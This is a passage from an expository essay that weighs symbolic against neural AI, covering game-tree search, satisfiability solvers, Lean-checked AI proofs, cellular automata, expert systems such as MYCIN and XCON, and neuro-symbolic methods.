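1. After A, Black has two replies, which lead to scores of 3 and 5. Black will choose the 3, so A is worth 3.
2. After B, the first reply the program examines leads to a score of 1. Black could choose that reply, so B is worth at most 1.
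3. White already has a move worth 3, so the program skips all of Black's other replies to B.

Skipping them never changes the program's choice. How much it saves depends on the order in which the program looks at moves. If it always happens to examine the best move first, the number of final positions it has to score drops from $b^d$ to

$$b^{\lceil d/2 \rceil} + b^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor} - 1$$

or roughly $b^{d/2}$. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. To look eight moves ahead, four for each side, a full search must score about 2.25 trillion positions, while alpha-beta needs as few as 3 million. At a million positions a second, that is 26 days against three seconds. The growth is still exponential, though, and even perfect ordering only doubles how far ahead the program can look in a given time.

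In 1997, 24 years after Lighthill's report, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It combined alpha-beta search on special hardware with a lot of chess knowledge that experts helped write. Its success fits Lighthill's remark about problem-specific heuristics, but not his expectation that people would give up.

### Solvers that learn from dead ends

Satisfiability solvers have improved even more, mostly since the 1990s. Suppose a hospital is deciding which nurses will work on Monday. Its many rules include these three:

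- If Ann and Dina both work, Eve works.
- If Dina works, Finn works.
- Eve and Finn never work together.

A solver might guess that Ann works, then make guesses about twenty other nurses, and then guess that Dina works. The rules now force Eve and Finn to work as well, but those two may not work together. An older program would undo its last guess and carry on. A modern solver traces the contradiction back to its causes and finds that the twenty guesses in between played no part. It adds a new rule, that Ann and Dina never work together, and returns to the point where it had guessed only about Ann. Without the new rule, it could run into the same contradiction again for each of the $2^{20}$ (more than a million) combinations of the other twenty nurses.

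In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used this kind of solver on the open question of whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$, such as 3, 4 and 5, are all the same colour. They showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. There are about $10^{2355}$ ways to colour 7,825 numbers. They split the problem into a million parts, and 800 processors finished in about two days.

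By comparison, trying every assignment of only 60 variables would take 37 years on the imaginary computer above. The Kalmykovs are therefore right about exhaustive search but wrong to treat it as the only symbolic method. Chip designers now routinely use satisfiability solvers to look for errors in circuits.

Solvers still fail on some small problems. A person can easily see that 20 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only 19 holes. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the basic kind of reasoning these solvers use needs proofs that grow exponentially with the number of pigeons to refute formulas claiming otherwise. Whether a problem is feasible to solve depends more on its structure than on its size, and people often can't tell in advance.

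Each rule a solver learns follows from earlier ones, so a separate, much simpler program can check the whole record. The record for the colouring problem was about 200 terabytes. A person could check any single step, but nobody will ever read the whole proof, so it does poorly on the comprehension criterion even though every part of it is symbolic.

### Networks that guess and programs that check

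Go was much harder for search than chess. A player often has about 250 legal moves, and nobody had managed to write good rules for scoring a position. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, learned both what to try and how to score it. At each turn it repeated the following steps many times:

1. One neural network suggested promising moves, and the program followed a line of them to a new position.
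2. Another network estimated who was winning there, and the program combined this estimate with the result of a quickly played-out game.
3. The program updated its record of every move on that line, and spent more of its time on moves that had done well.

It then played the move it had explored most. If a network could reliably narrow 250 moves to 5, looking ten moves ahead would involve about 10 million sequences instead of $10^{24}$.

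AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in 2016. In the game it lost, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had given about a one in ten thousand chance of being played, and it responded badly. A network that narrows the search can skip the right move, whereas alpha-beta skips only moves that cannot affect the result. In Go, there is no practical way to check whether the network has skipped the right move.

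In mathematics, proof assistants can check suggestions. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes one called Lean, which was introduced in 2013 and verifies proofs that people have rewritten as code. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one can write the numbers as $2a$ and $2b$ and look for a $c$ such that $2a + 2b = 2c$. Lean will accept $c = a + b$ and reject $c = ab$. The check is the same whether the suggestion came from a person, a neural network or a random guess.

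Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, used this to apply AlphaGo's approach to proofs. A network suggested a next step, Lean either rejected it or returned what remained to be proved, and the network was trained on the successful proofs. People translated the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof solved three of them. Some took it up to three days, far longer than contestants get.

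A year later, a language model from OpenAI did better without any such tools. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that the model scored 35 out of 42 points on the 2025 problems, within the contestants' time limits. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, so three former medallists had to grade them. Other groups were teaching language models to write Lean directly, as one participant described in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a forum for Lean users.

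By 2026, AI systems were producing checked proofs of new results:

- In May, Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reported that journals had accepted work by the company Axiom, which pairs readable proofs with Lean versions.
- In August, OpenAI published ten results on long-standing problems. According to Quartz, the Lean proofs of all ten contained no "sorry", the word that marks a step someone has yet to prove.
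- In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* gives the time as 88 hours to find the solution and 17 to formalise and verify it.
- In November, thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude had proved the best-known conjecture about prime numbers, and that Lean users had verified the proof.

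OpenAI's largest release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. OpenAI acknowledged that the rest might contain errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that it withdrew three within a day because of a sign error, a kind of mistake that Lean catches in any proof it checks. OpenAI also revised 14 others. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but worries about the majority that Lean has not checked.

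In these systems, how the network comes up with its suggestions is opaque, but people can check the finished proof with a program that doesn't depend on the network. This is close to the arrangement the Kalmykovs recommend, in which a symbolic system checks a neural one, and it works very well here. It doesn't need a cellular automaton, and the symbolic part doesn't have to find the answer, so the network handles most of the combinatorial explosion.

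A correct proof can still prove the wrong statement, which is a risk in any translation into formal language. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a study by Anders Hansen's team at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, but not the one in the paper. A more serious complaint concerns OpenAI's October claim about Yang–Mills theory, which is part of the foundations of particle physics. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that the Lean code proves only a weak kind of existence, which the official statement of the problem explicitly excludes.

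Mathematicians at a meeting in London in October also complained that many of the new papers were almost impossible to follow. Lean can confirm that such a proof is valid without helping anyone understand why the theorem is true.

### Can a cellular automaton avoid the search?

Kalmykov and Kalmykov claim to eliminate the explosion. They say one can derive the best solution directly, without searching, by giving each part of the system a local rule for optimal behaviour and letting a cellular automaton combine the results. The running time is then proportional to the size of the system and the length of the rules.

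That is true of a single step of a simulation. The grass on a grid of 50 by 50 cells took 98 steps to finish growing, so a computer has to make 245,000 cell updates, which is a trivial amount of work. But the simulation shows only what follows from one starting position and involves no choice, so there was no combinatorial explosion to eliminate.

The Kalmykovs' approach does replace a search for some problems. In a city of 20 by 20 square blocks, for example, there are about 138 billion shortest routes between opposite corners. Instead of comparing them, an automaton sends a signal from one corner, and each junction the signal reaches passes it to its neighbours at the next step. The signal arrives at the far corner after 40 steps, which is the length of the shortest route. The same rule finds the way around closed streets. However, ordinary programs also solve this problem quickly, by much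 the same method.

Locally optimal behaviour often doesn't produce the best overall result. Suppose a van on a straight road has customers 1 kilometre to the east, 2 kilometres to the west and 5 kilometres to the east. If it always drives to the nearest remaining customer, it goes 1 kilometre east, 3 back west and then 7 east, a total of 11. If it visits the western customer first and then drives east, the total is 9. The Kalmykovs could reply that a better theory would supply a better rule, but somebody would have to find that rule, and even a two-state automaton with the same neighbourhood as the Game of Life has $2^{512}$ possible rules.

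The explosion returns when someone wants a particular outcome from the grass model. A gardener with ten plants might ask where to put them so that grass covers the whole lawn as soon as possible. There are about $2.6 \times 10^{27}$ ways to choose ten cells out of 2,500, and a computer that simulated a billion of these plantings every second would need about 80 billion years to try them all. Spreading the plants out evenly is an obvious heuristic and probably a good one, but showing that no other arrangement is faster would take the kind of reasoning that proved the Swedish tour optimal.

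Running an automaton backwards can be hard too. The rule completely determines the next state, but a given state may have many predecessors or none. In 1995, Klaus Sutner proved that deciding whether a state of a finite cellular automaton has any predecessor is NP-complete in two or more dimensions. A fast method exists for automata on a single row of cells.

This is again a worst-case result, and the grass model is an easy case. The cells that are regenerating now are exactly those that held living plants one step ago, so anyone can read the previous generation off the grid. In the Game of Life, the grid doesn't show which cells were alive one step ago. To explain a patch of 10 by 10 cells, one has to consider the 12 by 12 cells that could have affected it, which have $2^{144}$ possible states. People who want to run the game backwards often use a satisfiability solver.

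There is also a general reason to doubt that automata could remove the fourth barrier. An ordinary computer can imitate any cellular automaton by updating its cells one at a time, and the work grows only with the number of cells and steps. So if an automaton could settle every satisfiability problem with a polynomial number of cells and steps, an ordinary computer could do so in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. That would resolve a famous open problem in mathematics, but the Kalmykovs don't mention NP-completeness.

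## Learning from data, an obstacle outside the list

Even a transparent program with exact terms, a shared ontology and no need to search would need someone to write its rules. The Kalmykovs leave this work off their list, although it was a constant problem for the people who built expert systems. Other common explanations of why symbolic AI declined are brittleness, the frame problem and weak perception.

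### Getting knowledge out of experts

*The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes the job of a knowledge engineer, which is to acquire specialists' knowledge, represent it in a program, and use it to build and explain lines of reasoning. In practice, the engineer interviews a specialist, writes rules, runs them on test cases and asks the specialist what went wrong. A loan officer might say that she looks at an applicant's income from last month. She might not remember that she averages seasonal workers' pay over the year until the program refuses a loan to a fruit picker in January.

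MYCIN, a program from Stanford in the 1970s, shows how well this could work. It recommended antibiotics using several hundred rules. One well-known rule runs roughly as follows: if the patient has a primary infection of the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile site, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, there is evidence of strength 0.7 that they are *Bacteroides*. If another rule supported the same conclusion with strength 0.4, MYCIN combined the two:

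$$0.7 + 0.4 \times (1 - 0.7) = 0.82$$

A doctor could read every rule, although the 0.7 was an expert's estimate and nobody could derive it from anything more basic.

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, compared MYCIN's prescriptions for ten difficult cases of meningitis with those of five Stanford specialists, three less senior people and the doctors who had treated the patients. Eight outside experts rated all the prescriptions without knowing that one set came from a computer. They accepted 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions, against an average of 55.5% for the five specialists and 30% for a medical student. In a case of tuberculous meningitis, MYCIN's prescription would have treated the disease, but five of the nine human prescriptions would not.

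MYCIN got 52 favourable ratings out of 80 and the best specialist got 50, but ten cases are too few to show that MYCIN was better. The result is good evidence that a rule-based program could match specialists on a narrow task, at least once people had examined the patients and written up the findings. But MYCIN never entered routine use. Yu and colleagues had left open whether doctors would accept it, what it would cost and who would be legally responsible, and none of these questions is on the Kalmykovs' list.

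### XCON and its 6,200 rules

XCON did enter routine use at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer. DEC let customers choose from about 400 components for its VAX computers, so most orders were unique and many lacked a necessary part. McDermott's *The Formative Years* describes how he built the program, which he called R1. The program checked each order, added missing parts and drew diagrams showing where everything went.

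XCON is close to a test of the Kalmykovs' list, because it faced hardly any of their barriers. The rules used simple comparisons, such as whether a cabinet had enough free slots for a module. The terms were names of components, and the ontology was DEC's own catalogue. The task typically took 1,000 steps with about three possible paths at each, which makes

$$3^{1000} \approx 10^{477}$$

possible sequences. But McDermott found that, with enough knowledge, the program could recognise what to do at each step and never had to go back.

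That knowledge was hard to get. The first version had 250 rules and could configure simple orders. McDermott guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed, but it needed another 500 rules, mostly for special situations. Experts often noticed what was missing only when they saw the program make a mistake. For two parts of the task, they wrongly swore that they had told him everything.

In a formal test in late 1979, the program made 12 mistakes on 50 orders, all of them easy to fix. DEC expected it to soon get at least 90% of orders right, but from May to December 1980 staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The reports had five roughly equally common causes. Only two were wrong or missing rules, so the rules were at fault in perhaps 16% of orders. The other three were errors in the component database, errors in the orders as typed in, and staff misunderstanding a correct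 answer. By 1986 the program had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95% to 98%, and one estimate put DEC's savings at \$25 million a year.

It kept growing. The later figures in the table come from *R1 And Beyond*, an account by Polit, a DEC employee, and from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, by Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987).

| Date | Rules | Main reason for the change |
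|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | First version, for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Special situations |
| June 1980 | 500 | A rewrite that removed duplicate and unnecessary rules |
| December 1980 | 850 | New functions and knowledge that was missing |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | More kinds of computer and new options |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Continued growth |

By 1987, about half of XCON's rules changed every year, or roughly 12 every working day. Soloway and colleagues considered the system's performance satisfactory but found it increasingly difficult to change, and DEC was already writing a successor in a new language. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, by Yen, Juang and MacGregor, explains part of the difficulty. Programmers of large systems usually don't specify what each rule is for, so the next programmer can read a rule without knowing what changing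 it will do.

DEC's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help from McDermott's university to take over the program. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC later trained people for the job with a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

DEC could not have derived all its rules from a general theory, as the Kalmykovs might say it should have done instead of collecting them one at a time. Many of the rules depended on what DEC's engineers had decided to build, and a theory could not have predicted next year's products.

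Organising rules better can make them easier to maintain. With ripple-down rules, an expert who sees a wrong answer adds an exception to the rule that produced it. The exception applies only to cases that reach that rule, so it is less likely to make correct answers to other cases wrong. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) uses activity logs from a company that sells such systems to show that experts were still adding knowledge after years of use. Long-term maintenance therefore seems possible, although experts still have to do the work.

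### Brittleness, the frame problem and perception

A program is brittle if it works on the cases its programmers had in mind and fails badly on others. Suppose someone who moved to the country last month applies for a loan. She has no credit record and therefore no recorded missed payments, so the three loan rules approve her if her income is high enough. A clerk would see that, without a record, the lender can't tell whether she repays her debts.

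The rule in this example contains an implicit condition, which looks like the second barrier, and a program with more general knowledge might have avoided the mistake. But XCON had exact terms and a narrow subject, and it still failed on unfamiliar orders because it lacked rules for them. Brittleness is therefore mostly a problem of acquiring knowledge. Neural networks have a similar weakness. The pedestrian detector, for example, did well by day but badly at night.

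The frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, is the difficulty of stating what an action leaves unchanged. Suppose a robot has been given the facts that a box is in the kitchen and that painting a box changes its colour. After painting the box, the robot cannot deduce that it is still in the kitchen, because none of its rules connect painting with location. Someone could add a rule for this, but 100 kinds of action and 500 properties make 50,000 combinations, and nearly all of them need a rule that the action leaves the property unchanged.

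This resembles combinatorial explosion, but the number of rules grows by multiplication, not exponentially. Logicians have also largely solved this version of the problem. Raymond Reiter's solution of 1991 needs only one rule for each property, listing everything that can change it. For location, the rule is roughly

$$\text{At}(x, l, t+1) \iff \text{MovedTo}(x, l, t) \lor \big(\text{At}(x, l, t) \land \lnot\text{MovedFrom}(x, l, t)\big)$$

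A thing is in a place if it has just moved there, or if it was there already and hasn't left. The Kalmykovs' grass model avoids the problem in a similar way, because its rules determine the next state of every cell, including those where nothing happens.

Both methods require someone to list every possible cause of change. If the robot moves a tray, the cup on the tray moves too, so the rule for location has to allow for that. Philosophers often use "frame problem" for the wider question of how a system can tell which of its beliefs an action affects. This question overlaps with Dreyfus's argument about background knowledge, so it falls partly under the second and third barriers.

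Weak perception doesn't fit any of the four barriers well. The number seven has an exact definition, but it is hard to write a rule that recognises a handwritten 7. The rule could look for a horizontal stroke joined to a slanting one, except that some people curve the top, some add a bar through the middle, and some write a 1 that looks much the same. The second barrier concerns words whose meanings are unclear, whereas the difficulty here is in connecting a clearly defined number to marks on a page. Perception is perhaps the worst case of the knowledge engineer's problem, because almost everyone is an expert at reading digits and nobody can say exactly how they do it.

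### Examples instead of rules

Machine learning gets round this because people can supply answers without explaining them. Someone labels thousands of images as 7 or not 7, and a network trains on them. Its early layers come to respond to simple features such as edges, and later layers combine these into larger shapes, so nobody has to list the features or the rules that combine them.

The best-known demonstration was the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. With five guesses per photograph, the entry by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton missed the right category 15.3% of the time, while the best entry from any other team missed it 26.2%. Their entry averaged the predictions of several networks, some of which had trained on additional images. Each network had about 60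 million weights, and training one took five or six days on two graphics processors.

The runner-up also learned from the labelled photographs and wasn't symbolic AI, but it used image features that people had designed by hand. The result therefore shows the advantage of learning the features as well, rather than an advantage over symbolic methods, which hardly competed.

Labelling still takes work, but much less per fact. At five seconds a photograph, one person could label 1.2 million photographs in about 1,700 hours, or less than a working year. The real effort was greater, because several people checked each label and rejected many candidate photographs. But they didn't need to know how to program or to work out how they recognised a dog. More computing power also helps, because it lets a larger network learn from more examples, whereas it would not have helped McDermott find the rules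 he was missing.

Language models took this further, because the next word in a text serves as the label for the words before it. A company can train a model on an enormous amount of text without anyone labelling it, although most companies then use human ratings to improve the model's behaviour.

Learning also has disadvantages, as XCON's task shows. When DEC introduced a new disk drive, an engineer could write down its cable length and power needs the same day, but there were no past orders to learn from. If XCON made a mistake, a programmer could usually find the rule responsible and correct it. A learned model with the same fault might need new examples and further training, which could change its other answers. Rules are still a sensible choice when people know them exactly and change them deliberately, as with tax rates.

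### Sutton's bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, generalised from cases like ImageNet in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers like to build their own understanding of a subject into their programs, and this usually helps at first.
2. Computing gets much cheaper over time, but programs that rely on built-in knowledge are often badly placed to take advantage of it.
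3. General methods that can use more computing eventually overtake them. This happened in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.
4. Researchers should therefore build in ways of discovering knowledge, instead of the knowledge they have already discovered.

Sutton names two general methods, learning and search. His argument counts against knowledge that people write by hand, including Cyc's millions of assertions and the axioms that the Kalmykovs plan to have experts write for every subject. It doesn't count against symbols as such, because search is a symbolic method.

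The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that the human effort had only moved elsewhere. People had designed convolutional networks to recognise a thing wherever it appears in an image, and they had collected and labelled the training data. He also thought the cost of computing would not keep falling as it had. Guo and Liu's success with a smaller, purpose-built network for cellular automata supports his point about design.

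Sutton's examples also come from fields where feedback is easy to get. A program can play millions of games of Go against itself, but researchers can't produce millions of meningitis cases for it to learn from. Chess is also a mixed example because Deep Blue relied on expert knowledge. These objections limit Sutton's argument but don't overturn it. Brooks is right that people still choose the design and the data, but they no longer have to explain how they recognise a dog, which they couldn't do.

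### Abstract puzzles

Some defenders of symbolic AI accept that networks are good at perception but argue that abstract reasoning needs explicit symbols. Gary Marcus argued this in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020). The Kalmykovs agree and describe logical cause-and-effect models as the speciality of symbolic AI. They also repeat Lenat's comparison of modern AI to a patient whose left hemisphere, responsible for logical thinking, is completely damaged.

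ARC-AGI-2 is a reasonable test of this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be to delete every shape except the largest and give that shape the colour of the dot in the corner. The designers kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts.

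In May 2025, the best AI systems scored about 3%. In OpenAI's September 2026 table, the best score was 95.0%. That score deserves some caution because OpenAI was reporting its own results and developers may have trained their models on similar puzzles. Even so, a rise this large is hard to reconcile with the claim that learned models cannot do abstract reasoning of this kind. Nobody wrote rules for each puzzle by hand, as a knowledge engineer would have done.

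The scores don't show how the models reach their answers. As Wiener pointed out about his boxes, very different structures can behave alike. A model might use something like symbols internally, or many overlapping patterns that happen to work on these puzzles. Modern language models often write out their reasoning, and some write and run short programs. A model that solves a puzzle by writing a program uses explicit symbols, although it learned to do so from data.

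It is also possible for a network to carry out logic exactly. Kalmykov and Kalmykov complain that transformers don't use operations such as AND, OR and XOR (exclusive or, meaning one or the other but not both). Let $a$ and $b$ each be 1 for true or 0 for false. Two hidden units of the kind in the loan network are enough for all three:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; a + b), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; a + b - 1)$$

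$$a \text{ AND } b = h_2, \qquad a \text{ OR } b = h_1 - h_2, \qquad a \text{ XOR } b = h_1 - 2h_2$$

For example, if both inputs are true, $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 1$, so XOR gives 0. Finding out whether training produces units like these in a large model requires experiments such as the one that changed Texas to California inside Claude, rather than a test score.

### Rules that people don't have to write

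Symbolic programs can learn too. In inductive logic programming, a program receives facts and examples and searches for rules that explain them. Given a list of parents and children and a few examples of grandparents, it can find

$$\text{Parent}(x, y) \land \text{Parent}(y, z) \Rightarrow \text{Grandparent}(x, z)$$

This rule works for any family, and a person can read it. Some learned rules generalise even further. Ute Schmid used the Tower of Hanoi as an example in a talk included in *(Actual) Neurosymbolic AI*, Hitzler, Shimizu and colleagues' report of a July 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl. The puzzle is to move a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move $n$ discs, one moves the top $n-1$ to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then puts the others on top of it. A program that learns this rule from small stacks can solve the puzzle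 for a stack of any height.

Learning rules brings back combinatorial explosion. If each applicant has 50 yes-or-no properties, there are about 3.7 million possible conditions that combine four of them, and about 137 billion that combine eight. Someone also has to supply the vocabulary. A program given the concept "parent" can find "grandparent", but it can't start from family photographs. A single wrong record can also rule out the correct rule unless the program tolerates exceptions.

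Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or provers, and aim to get the advantages of both approaches. The 34 researchers at the Dagstuhl seminar found it hard to say exactly which systems belong in this category. Hitzler and colleagues list open questions such as whether the part that learns must be a neural network and whether language models already count as neuro-symbolic. Schmid said the main remaining challenges include learning general rules from a few examples and combining that with learning to perceive.

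The most extensive review is Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano's *Symbols and Neurons*, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in July 2026. It covers 273 studies of symbolic methods for explaining or constraining deep networks:

- 79 extract rules or similar descriptions from a network after training.
- 71 add symbolic knowledge during training, for example by penalising answers that break a rule.
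- 123 build the two kinds of component into one system.

Studies in the last group report that their systems learn from fewer examples and produce reasoning that people can trace. Studies that add knowledge during training mostly aim to make networks more robust or make them obey constraints. But Stan and colleagues found that the studies evaluated their systems in many ways, which makes the gains hard to compare. Few of the studies tested the explanations on people, which is a serious gap because participants in the apartment experiments sometimes did worse when they could see a model's weights.

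Zhang and Sheng (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, were more pessimistic about transparency. They sorted 191 studies into five classes by how readable the systems' intermediate representations and decisions were. They put 74 in the least explainable class, 110 in the next, and seven in the other three combined. The classification depends on their judgement, but it gives little support to the idea that adding a symbolic component makes a whole system transparent.

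### Adding two handwritten digits

One of the designs that Zhang and Sheng discuss can be used to add handwritten digits. A neural network looks at each image and works out which digit it shows, and an explicit rule adds the two digits. In a common version of this design, the network gives a probability for every digit. If $p_i$ is the probability that the first image shows $i$, and $q_j$ the probability that the second shows $j$, the probability that the sum is $s$ is

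$$P(s) = \sum_i p_i\, q_{s-i}$$

Suppose the network gives the first image a 90% probability of being a 3 and a 10% probability of being an 8, and gives the second a 100% probability of being a 5. The system then gives a 90% probability to a sum of 8 and a 10% probability to a sum of 13.

Every step after the network is transparent. A person can check the addition, and nobody needs to teach the system that 3 and 5 make 8. But the step from pixels to digits is as opaque as in any other network, so Zhang and Sheng put the design in their least explainable class. That seems a little harsh, since a person can inspect half of the work.

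The formula also lets the system learn from sums alone, without labels for the individual digits, because training can trace an error in the sum back to the network's probabilities. This saves labelling, but the network can learn the wrong digits. Suppose every training example shows one 3 and one 5, with the answer 8. The network could learn to call every 3 a 5 and every 5 a 3 and still get every training sum right. Shown two 3s, the system would then explain its answer as 5 + 5 = 10, which is correct arithmetic on two misread digits.

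Adding examples in which two 3s make 6 would correct this particular mistake. Anyone who can read digits could also spot it by comparing the explanation with the images, but if the images were tissue samples, the check would require a pathologist.
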